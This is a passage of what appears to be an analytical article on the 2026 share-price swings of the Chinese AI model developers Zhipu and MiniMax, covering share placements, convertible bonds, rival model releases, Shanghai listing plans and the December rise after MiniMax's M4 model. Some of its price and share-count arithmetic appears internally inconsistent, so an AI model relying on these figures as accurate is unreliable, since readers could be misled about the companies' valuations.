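Both companies asked investors for more money that week. Zhipu priced its HK$31.4 billion share sale at HK$1,588 a share, 13% below the close on 8 July. Its shares still rose as much as 9% the next morning, to HK$1,989, according to Cao (2026) in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*. A discounted sale usually pushes the market price down towards the offer price.

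MiniMax raised HK$16.04 billion by selling new shares and HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, according to *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds* by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised MiniMax. *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company wanted the money for computing infrastructure and model development.

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. MiniMax's bonds pay no interest, so lenders were counting mainly on the shares rising. If the shares stay below the exchange price, MiniMax has to repay HK$6.5 billion (about US$830 million) in cash in 2027. That is nearly three times its adjusted loss for the first half of the year, and repaying it could leave the company short of money for computing power. Companies normally set the exchange price above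 the market price at the time, and by December MiniMax's shares were 42% below even the HK$268 it had charged for the new shares.

On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said was close to Anthropic's Fable 5 in ability. K3 came first in the world in one independent ranking. Gordon reports that Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days. He says they were more than 1,100% above the issue price in mid-July, or about HK$1,400, so the fall probably took them to around HK$850. At that price, investors who had paid HK$1,588 a week earlier would have lost almost half their money.

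Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output, more than three times as much as GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 had been the leading Chinese model for only about a month, and Zhipu's June gains depended heavily on that position. Investors who had bought Zhipu shares expecting a lasting lead had to consider that each new model might stay ahead for only a few weeks. Other technology shares also fell, though the main American index of chip companies lost only 1.6%. Zhipu's shares then rebounded by nearly 30% at one point on 21 July, so investors may have overreacted at first.

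### The Shanghai listing plans

Zhipu announced on 1 June that it would apply to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. MiniMax's plan for a mainland listing had become public two days earlier. A second listing would give each company another way to raise money and let mainland investors buy the shares without Stock Connect.

On 18 June the market expected both applications to move faster, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). Zhipu's shares were up more than 15% at one point that day, so hopes for the Shanghai applications may have added to the excitement over GLM-5.2.

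Neither company appears to have begun trading in Shanghai by 5 December. On 4 December MiniMax was worth about RMB47 billion, less than a quarter of the value required for one of its two possible routes to a Shanghai listing.

### The autumn decline

Zhipu's shares were still at HK$740 on 17 September, when the company raised its revenue forecast. On 15 October both companies' shares fell more than 10%. According to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股持续走低 MINIMAX跌超6%* (2026), Zhipu's shares dropped below HK$500 during trading on 20 October, which made the company worth less than US$30 billion.

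MiniMax did not split its shares, which would have lowered the price by swapping each share for several cheaper ones without changing the company's value. *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊, 2026) gives a market value of HK$61.755 billion at HK$175.20 a share, which implies 352 million shares, about as many as MiniMax had after its July sale.

A split doesn't fit Zhipu's share prices either. If Zhipu had split each share into two, HK$500 would equal HK$1,000 before the split, a gain of 35% in a month when the shares were falling. Zhipu raised US$5 billion in shares and debt in September. Even if all of that had come from new shares sold at HK$740, the company would have had about 519 million shares and been worth US$33 billion at HK$500. On any plausible share count, Zhipu's value fell below US$40 billion between mid-September and 20 October.

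MiniMax fell another 13.8% on 25 November and closed at a record low of HK$87.40, 47% below its issue price and 93% below its March high. That valued the company at US$3.9 billion, less than twice what it had raised in July. The shares fell even though MiniMax had announced three days earlier that an internal model had found practical attacks on several previously unbroken encryption schemes.

证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* attributes the fall to the lock-up expiry, larger losses, fiercer competition and a shortage of computing power. All four are real problems, but by October investors had known about the lock-up and the losses for weeks or months. Fiercer competition fits the timing better, since larger rivals had started cutting prices by the end of August.

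The two shares also fell together on 15 and 20 October and again on 16 and 20 November, which suggests a common cause. Rising American interest rates could explain some of the fall, but not most of it. Goldman Sachs's chief China equity strategist expected them to keep rising until March 2027, and higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits many years away. But raising an investor's required return from 10% to 12% a year cuts the value of a profit ten years away by only about a sixth.

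Anthropic's stock market listing may have mattered more. Many investors had bought Zhipu in the spring as the closest available substitute for Anthropic, and after the listing they could buy Anthropic itself. Anthropic's shares closed at a record high at the start of December, according to another headline in 每日经济新闻, which also shows that investors had not turned against model developers in general. This explanation is plausible, but no dated report links the October falls to the listing.

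MiniMax's share price fell 20.5% from 16 to 18 November, even though mainland investors using Stock Connect bought HK$596 million more of its shares than they sold. At roughly HK$120 a share, their net purchases came to about 5 million shares, or about 3% of the free float at that point. In May, the same number of shares would have been almost 30% of the float.

### The jump on 3 and 4 December

The shares had begun to recover before December. Both rose more than 20% during trading on 27 November, as other technology shares rebounded. MiniMax then gained 19% on 3 December and 17% on 4 December, about 39% in total, because of its new model, M4.

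The first day's gain came from speculation about a new model, set off by a social media post on the afternoon of 3 December, according to headlines listed by 信報財經新聞's *AI丨MiniMax推新模型M4 算力約束下充分利用國產晶片*. MiniMax released M4 that evening. The next morning its shares rose as much as 48%. They peaked at HK$195.80, according to now.com財經's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* (2026), and closed about a fifth lower.

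Investors were interested in M4 partly because it runs well on Chinese chips. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and these take up fast memory, which is scarce in China. M4 needs a quarter as much of this memory per token as the previous design and moves rarely used results to ordinary solid-state drives. The lower memory use helps agents most because their inputs are long.

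MiniMax reported that, at the same output speed, a Huawei chip running M4 produced three times as many tokens as Nvidia's GB300 running Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. The Huawei chip has about 13% of the GB300's computing power. But the test compared different models as well as different chips, so it is mainly evidence of M4's efficiency. 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) reports that MiniMax did not train M4 on Chinese chips. Chinese chips can ease MiniMax's shortage of computing power for serving customers, but the company still needs other chips to develop new models.

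M4 also costs more, at $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, about 2.6 times the price of the M2 series. MiniMax's last large price increase, with M3, lasted about a week. Two days of trading are too few to tell whether customers will accept this one.

Other explanations fit less well. Both companies were due to join the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December, so index funds needed to buy both. CITIC Securities had also pointed out that bets against Hong Kong technology shares were unusually large, and that investors closing them could strengthen a rebound. Either could have added to MiniMax's gains. But Zhipu rose only about 3% on the first day and 2% on the second, according to 马 and 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026), and the Hang Seng Tech Index fell on both days.

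Investors traded more than HK$14 billion of MiniMax shares on 4 December, about a quarter of the company's value. The price still moved almost as sharply as in the spring, even though the shares were no longer scarce. A small free float can make such swings larger, but they can evidently happen without one.

At that day's close, MiniMax was worth about US$7 billion and its shares were 6% below their issue price. Zhipu's shares were still at three times their issue price, and the company was worth about US$21 billion, or US$24 billion if the whole September fundraising had been in shares. A value of US$40 billion at HK$360 a share would have required about 870 million Zhipu shares, nearly twice as many as the company had after the July sale. Zhipu was worth about 12 times its September ARR, down from a multiple of 363 on 29 May, and MiniMax was worth less than 9 times its August ARR, down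 from a multiple of 112.
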